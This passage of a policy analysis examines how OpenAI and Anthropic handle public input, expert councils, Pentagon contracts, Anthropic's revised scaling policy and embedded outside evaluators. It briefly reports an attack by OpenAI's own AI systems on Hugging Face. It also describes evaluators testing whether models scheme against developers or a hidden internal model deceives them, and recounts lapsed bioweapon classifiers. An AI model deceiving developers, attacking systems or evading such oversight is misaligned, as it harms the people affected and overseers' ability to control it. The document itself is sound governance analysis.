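So readers can trace a public preference into the text, but it did not change the text much. The April rule would probably have allowed the essay too. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to apply, from changes of principle, and this was a clarification.

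Two other additions in the October version may have come from the survey. One says models should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, as the researcher had proposed. The other is an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. Participants and the ranker had disagreed about critiques of pseudoscience, among other subjects. But OpenAI was rewriting the self-harm rule anyway, to cover delusions and mania, and was consulting clinicians about users in distress, so it might well have added the suicide clause without asking the public.

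### What OpenAI turned down

According to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, and many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the political content proposal for the time being and deferred the one on erotica.

OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. The survey asked people what they would like to happen in a single conversation, and OpenAI pointed out that its study could not capture the effects of producing such content at scale. A man who wants help persuading his undecided sister may see no harm in a letter written just for her, but he isn't considering what happens when a campaign orders a million such letters. OpenAI heard the objection to its rule and explained why it kept the rule, and a promise to engage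 requires nothing more.

In August, OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work before allowing erotica. By mid-October, less than two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would soon offer "erotica for verified adults", O'Brien (2025) reported in *Dating chatbot expert*. The expert quoted in the headline thought that ChatGPT's subscriptions were not earning much and that erotic content would bring in "quick money".

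The dates make it doubtful that OpenAI was responding to what the public asked for in the survey. Well before the results came out, the April Model Spec mentioned that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since May 2024, and that OpenAI was exploring one. The survey confirmed a demand that the company knew about and had a commercial reason to meet.

The October Model Spec still barred models from writing erotica, but OpenAI had lowered the ban's place in the hierarchy of rules. In April the ban was at the platform level, the highest. In October OpenAI moved it down one level, to the rules that the company itself can lift for some users, and gave age as an example of a reason to vary such rules. The rule against targeted political persuasion stayed at the highest level. A reader who compared only the wording of the ban would have missed that OpenAI had made exceptions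 possible.

### Disagreement among the participants

The survey also showed how hard it would be for OpenAI to simply do what the public wants. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released around 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written, covering 986 requests. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Some wanted only a factual reply, and others wanted the model to discuss the harm to women.

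The researchers produced a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria for each request. They warned that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group. For Senegal, it keeps the neutral tone and the mention of gender equality but drops the religious context.

To test whether the criteria applied beyond the original answers, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank new responses. When the criteria favoured one response over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. A company can therefore use a survey like this to learn roughly what a group prefers and still disappoint a large share of its members. The researchers offered the data as a way to examine models and debate values, and stressed that the criteria represented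 the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI did well on timing, because it consulted people while it could still change the text. It was also fairly open, publishing its method, data, and reasons for refusing popular proposals. But the clearest change made little difference, and OpenAI was already planning the largest change the public wanted.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic had given the public a more direct role in 2023, though only in an experiment. The company trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), published by Anthropic, describes how the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals.

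The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. They trained a small model on each text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

These participants wrote rules, whereas OpenAI's ranked answers and left the company to infer the rules. Anthropic also trained a model on the full constitution they wrote. The experiment went well by Anthropic's own measures, but the company did not put that model on sale. In 2024 it added only one principle from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial model Claude 3, asking the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

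Groves and colleagues (2023), in *Going Public*, help to explain why. They interviewed 12 people, some of them practitioners at AI companies and others experts on the subject, about involving the public in AI development. The interviewees generally believed in it, and described several obstacles:

- Participation costs a lot of money and staff time.
- The people who care about it are scattered across a company and work separately.
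- Some practitioners worry about exploiting the participants.
- Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do.
- A general-purpose model has no obvious public. The makers of a tool for hospital wards can ask nurses and patients, but it is unclear whom the makers of a chatbot should ask.

Groves and colleagues concluded that companies took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions. Their twelve interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle is, but the later record fits the conclusion. OpenAI has since made progress on some of the obstacles. Its automated ranker makes thousands of opinions easier to process, and the company published its data voluntarily. Neither improvement gives participants any power, and a company that solved every practical problem could still prefer to make the decisions itself.

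### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

Experts might have more influence than survey participants, because they can follow an issue for months and their resignation would attract attention. In October 2025, the same week the plan for erotica made the news, OpenAI announced a council to advise it on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect people's emotions and mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported that the council had eight members, from institutions such as Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford.

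OpenAI chose the members of its expert council. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) defines their role as advising, posing questions and helping to describe what healthy interactions with AI look like. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company added. The council meets regularly with OpenAI's teams, but it has no veto and no stated right to publish its advice. Unlike the council, the outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI have the job of examining the company's models and safeguards. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six council members, none of them from Stanford or Oxford, and gave no explanation.

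OpenAI credits some council members with a modest effect on one product. It consulted them individually about parental controls before the council formally existed. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and their comments made the messages more caring in tone. OpenAI is the only source for this, but the claim is specific and plausible. The advice came early, and following it required very little of the company.

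Erotica was a harder test, because the advice threatened a product OpenAI expected to sell. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that council members had unanimously objected in January, when OpenAI told them it was going ahead with the product. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks. One member warned that the company could end up creating a "sexy suicide coach".

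OpenAI had announced the feature three months before that meeting, so the experts were commenting on a decision that was already public but not yet carried out. OpenAI could easily have asked them in October, when they met its staff in person about a week before the council was announced.

OpenAI postponed the feature in March, saying it had more important work to do, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The council got the result it wanted, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed. The newspaper also described concerns among staff and investors, and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time to concentrate on its main products. The company said it wanted more research on the effects of sexually explicit chats, which is close to what worried the experts. It did not publish their advice or a response to it.

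Without the leak, outsiders would have known only that eight experts were advising the company and that a product was late. When outsiders don't know what a council advised, its members' reputations can add credibility to a decision that all of them opposed. If OpenAI published a short summary of the council's advice and the company's reply after each major decision, the public could judge the arrangement and the company would still make the final decision.

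### The Pentagon agreement

OpenAI did not consult the public before it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and it is not known to have consulted any outside council. It knew what some of its employees thought, because they had signed the joint letter with Google staff. Altman announced the agreement on the evening of 27 February 2026, hours after the government had moved to cut off Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

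He presented the deal as one with firm limits, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI published part of the contract over the weekend, and critics noticed that the limits relied heavily on existing law. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes. The weapons clause barred the models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. Such a promise adds little to existing rules, particularly if the customer can change them.

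Surveillance was the most urgent concern. An agency could have fed purchased location records to the models and argued that the contract allowed this, as with Google's later agreement.

Customers reacted faster than employees could. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Employees criticised the deal publicly as well as inside the company. On 2 March, three days after the announcement, Altman posted a message that he had sent to staff. He said that OpenAI should not have rushed, and that the deal had looked both "sloppy" and "opportunistic". He also announced new terms:

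- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals.
- This covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government has bought.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, may not use the service unless the two sides modify the contract.

The second term addressed the critics' main objection. Under the revised text, an agency that used purchased records to profile protesters would breach the contract even if the practice were legal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for exceptions, since an official could say that information about Americans had turned up in a search aimed at foreigners. The permission for all lawful purposes and the clause on weapons did not change.

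This is better evidence than the survey or the council of a change that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI revised the terms three days after the first version, with a protest in between, and its chief executive admitted the mistake. Google's employees won no comparable change to their company's Pentagon agreement two months later. One likely reason is that OpenAI depends heavily on individual users, who can switch to a competitor in minutes, whereas few people would give up Google's search engine and email over a contract.

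However, OpenAI probably gave up little by making the revision. The Pentagon accepted it within days, presumably because it was reluctant to lose a second AI supplier or did not plan to use OpenAI's models in the ways the new limits restricted. OpenAI kept the contract, whose undisclosed clauses could still weaken those limits.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March, after the revision. She objected that the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards, and that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation. Altman had already largely conceded that the company acted too hastily. OpenAI had spent months asking 1,000 people how a chatbot should answer questions about politics and sex, but it held no comparable consultation before settling the first version of its terms for military use.

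## Anthropic: a revised safety policy and a refusal to the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy that dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The same day Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded under threat that the company give up two of its public limits on the military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused two days later.

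### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what protection each calls for, then tests its models as they improve. One of these capability thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For this threshold, Anthropic uses a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Filters known as classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, outsiders can earn bounties for finding ways around them, and tighter security makes the model harder to steal.

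In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

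The policy has always had a clause allowing it to be changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. The trust can't veto revisions, so the policy is not a binding limit. But this procedure is much more open than Google's was in 2025, when Google deleted its list of prohibited uses without mentioning the deletion.

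Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's lifetime clause had no exception for safety concerns that its researchers felt they could rely on.

### Pausing, thresholds and outside review

The current policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

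- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them.

If Anthropic is two months ahead of a careless rival, neither situation applies, and the company may carry on. This could easily be the usual case, since Amodei has written that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it had always been free to do so.

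The thresholds have also become harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic originally named specific tests and listed the controls each safety level required. In 2024 it replaced the tests, which could miss new dangers, with an overall argument that its models were far enough from a threshold. In 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk was contained. It also moved its most demanding standards into a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Replacing fixed tests and controls with arguments makes technical sense, because a list of controls written in 2023 might be useless against a model built in 2026. But a journalist can find out whether a company installed a particular control far more easily than whether its argument was strong.

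Anthropic has, by contrast, expanded outside review. It added input from outside experts in 2024, and since February 2026 it has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the full text and publish an opinion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer. The board and the trust must both approve a report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. That last rule gives the trustees a veto, so it ranks higher on Arnstein's ladder than anything Google or OpenAI offered in the cases above.

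In the first review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

Anthropic has also used the reports to disclose its own failures. In August 2026 it revealed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy required these classifiers, among other protections. The lapse shows that even a precise safeguard can fail unnoticed, though outsiders might never have heard of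 it without the new reports.

### Which revisions loosened the policy

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The reasons here come from its changelog and its public explanations.

| Version | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Mixed: a new threshold for AI research and more outside input, but fewer fixed tests and longer intervals between them | A year's experience |
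| 2.1, March 2025 | Mixed: another weapons threshold, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Practicality |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Looser: Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders mattered little to the risks at that level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | Competition and weak regulation |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold | Readers found the wording unclear |
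| 3.2, late April 2026 | Tighter: the trust gained its powers over outside review | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: a new definition of the threshold for novel weapons | A better match to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Mixed: redactions disclosed, but a narrower research threshold and fewer staff with access to full reports | Difficulty of definition; confidentiality in a growing company |

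Some of these revisions are what one hopes an adaptation clause will produce. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had broken its own rules in small ways during the first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The explanation is believable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which had just missed the deadline.

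Version 2.2 looks worse. Anthropic relaxed the security standard at about the time it had to meet it, in the same month that it first released models with Level 3 safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world might end up less safe. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

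The argument is serious, but Anthropic learned little from it about the dangers of AI. Anthropic already had powerful competitors in 2023, when it made the promise to pause. It had since learned that governments had not required those competitors to make similar promises. Its evidence about the danger favored keeping the promise. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also acknowledged that the dilemma it described had "not yet arisen", so the promise had apparently not yet stopped it from doing anything.

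In its changelog, Anthropic names nobody outside the company whom it consulted before the rewrite. The employee who led the work wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which was plenty of time to ask outsiders. He took significant responsibility for the change and pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

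Some readers thought the old policy had made an actual commitment, not just given the impression of one. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had never told him the policy depended on what other companies did. At most, they had said it would change as the company learned. He called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, likewise describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. People cannot tell from a clause permitting revision which parts of a promise they can rely on, and anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise would have a fair complaint.

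Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company had given up on hard commitments but credited it for admitting this. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he wrote. That seems right, but it is a low standard for a company whose reputation rested partly on the original commitment.

### The threshold and the six-week delay

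The new policy soon faced a test. One way to cross its threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If a year of normal progress would make training nine times as effective, counting both extra computing power and better methods, a year of doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective.

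Anthropic narrowed this definition twice in 2026. In April it said that making researchers twice as productive would not meet it. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count either, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A suspicious reader could conclude that the company was raising the threshold as its models approached it. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. METR calculated the figure as 1.97 from the unredacted report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

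Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against the suspicion, since the company could have waited for clearer evidence. But it made the announcement in a filing for its stock market launch. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and observed that the company had not published enough of the forecasts behind the decision for outsiders to assess them.

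Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop development. Anthropic's plan at this point calls for ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical development work. AI would search these logs for suspicious conduct by employees or other AI systems.

On 30 November, however, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 people to safety work.

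Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and he did not present it as a policy requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days.

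A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if a lead is only a few months long, but investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but weaker evidence that it would do so if its investors objected, which is when the old promise would have mattered most.

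### The two limits and the ultimatum

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and had relaxed its usual terms for national security work. But it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. An autonomous weapon in this sense could select a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and fire. The surveillance ban covered even lawful surveillance, such as profiling protesters from purchased location records.

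In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put any-lawful-use terms into its AI contracts, and the two limits were incompatible with them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, gives most of the following sequence:

- 24 February: Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by the 27th.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
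- 27 February: Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from commercial activity with the company.
- 3 March: he formally determined that Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk".
- 6 March: the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of the deadline, and Google accepted any-lawful-use terms two months later.

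### The lawsuits and the government's argument

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

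In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. It reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation under way overseas. The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

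The government's case is stronger than Anthropic's admirers tend to admit. A commander relying on software during an attack cannot stop to argue with the supplier about what the contract means. The democratic argument for Google's agreement also applies here, since Amodei was not elected. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, written for a conservative legal site, Eastman (2026) took the central point to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

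That would justify ending the contract and buying from someone else. It less clearly justifies the designation, which also restricts other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt it or spy through it. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, which does not seem to fit that definition.

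In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic's supporters in the case have included former military leaders, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of Google and OpenAI acting in a personal capacity. Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

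### What the refusal cost

The direct loss was at most $200 million, the value of the contract. If the money was spread evenly over two years, roughly $135 million remained when Anthropic refused.

The designation could cost Anthropic much more, but the amount is hard to estimate. A defence contractor with 10,000 engineers might have only 2,000 working on Pentagon projects. The other 8,000 could in principle keep using Claude, but the contractor might drop it altogether to avoid running two systems or making an expensive mistake. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains of this kind of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Hegseth's first order, which covered any commercial activity with Anthropic, would have been even more damaging.

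The refusal also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the dispute became public, and Amodei says that Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices helps it recruit. By November the company was strong enough to sell shares to the public. The benefits may have outweighed the losses, but Anthropic could not have counted on that in February, when it had three days to decide and a very powerful customer was threatening it. A company that saw the limits only as advertising would probably have found some wording it could sign, as OpenAI did.

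The refusal was narrow, though. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic entered the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest while negotiating over the limits. The proposal may have been consistent with Anthropic's position, since a person would have controlled the drones by voice, but that largely depends on whether the person chose each target or only told the swarm to clear an area. Either way, Anthropic was willing to help build military drone systems, which many who praised its stand might not have expected. Google withdrew from the same contest after an ethics review, so on this decision alone, Google would have looked more cautious.

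In refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic backed its own judgment against that of an elected government. The dispute is evidence that the company meant what its contract said, but standing firm is different from humility, and the dispute is little evidence of whether Anthropic listens to people who disagree with it.

### Why one commitment held

Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause also applied to the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic rejected it in that case. The argument was that a careful company that holds back only makes room for less careful ones. By that reasoning, refusing Hegseth's terms was pointless, because OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within a day or so. Anthropic could also have argued that it would have more influence over military AI by working with the Pentagon.

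The two decisions can be reconciled. A company may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong even if somebody else will do it, while treating the pace of AI development as a question of overall risk. Anthropic also had much more to lose from a long pause. It could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still build leading models, but pausing while its competitors carried on might have ended its position at the frontier and eliminated most of its revenue.

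The promise to pause was also much easier to abandon than the two limits. Anthropic's managers needed only their board's approval, and no model was on hold pending the decision. To give up the limits, they would have had to sign Hegseth's terms by a public deadline, while employees of Google and OpenAI were signing a letter calling for limits on military AI.

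## Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to alarm over an attack by OpenAI's own AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

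OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these took place shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, thought that was too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it, for instance by corrupting the model meant to replace it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which testing a model cannot reveal. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

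### The terms

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said they could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

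A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four evaluators and gave each a specific task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
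- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each member of Transluce's team |
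| People and duration | Six people, ongoing | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, at close to the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and documents, according to the task |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic outlined a broad role in September | OpenAI agrees a topic with each evaluator. METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
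| Who pays | METR accepts no money from AI companies, but uses their models free of charge | Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Can the company block a report? | No | Not as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can it redact or delay? | It can require redactions of sensitive information | It can redact confidential information and request delays |
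| Can it end the arrangement? | Yes | The pilots expire unless OpenAI agrees to more |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but also that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a separate pledge to the White House and did not mention Altman's. Apollo accepted less access than an employee has, seven weeks after writing in late September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's.

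OpenAI could fairly answer that this is only a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. If OpenAI widens the access then, Altman will have kept his promise, but late. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, so readers should be able to check whether he has kept it.

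### Talking to employees

A review's findings can depend heavily on whom the reviewer talks to. Microsoft's first review of its Israeli contracts, for example, apparently relied on the word of staff in Israel. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", and that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

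OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer knows that her managers cut short a safety test to meet a deadline. If she is on the list, she can tell Apollo, which can then look for records of the test or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal, but not what she said. If she is not on the list, she would have to tell the company that she wanted to discuss its failings, and many people in her position would keep quiet. An evaluator who could read Slack might have found the managers' messages without involving her.

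Some control over interviews is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator who published every complaint would soon publish something false. Requiring confirmation deals with that problem, but the list of approved interviewees instead restricts what evaluators hear. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

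### What the public gets to read

A company without the power to veto a report can still redact most of its persuasive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable justification, especially from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors speed up theirs.

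For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. That is broader than the narrow redactions it described in October, although METR may have done the work under a separate agreement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether that material mattered to the findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had explained why such gaps are a serious problem a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it was premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants broadly agree on what counts as income, but AI evaluators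 have no such rules. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts who might have read the evidence differently could not see it.

Even so, the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report that it was still below its twofold threshold. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It nevertheless agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic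 risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

OpenAI's restriction on Transluce could keep more important findings from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. If it discovered that the internal model was deceiving its developers, it could not tell the public, even though internal use is the stage of development that worried Apollo most. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access and redactions there. The committee is a better recipient than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

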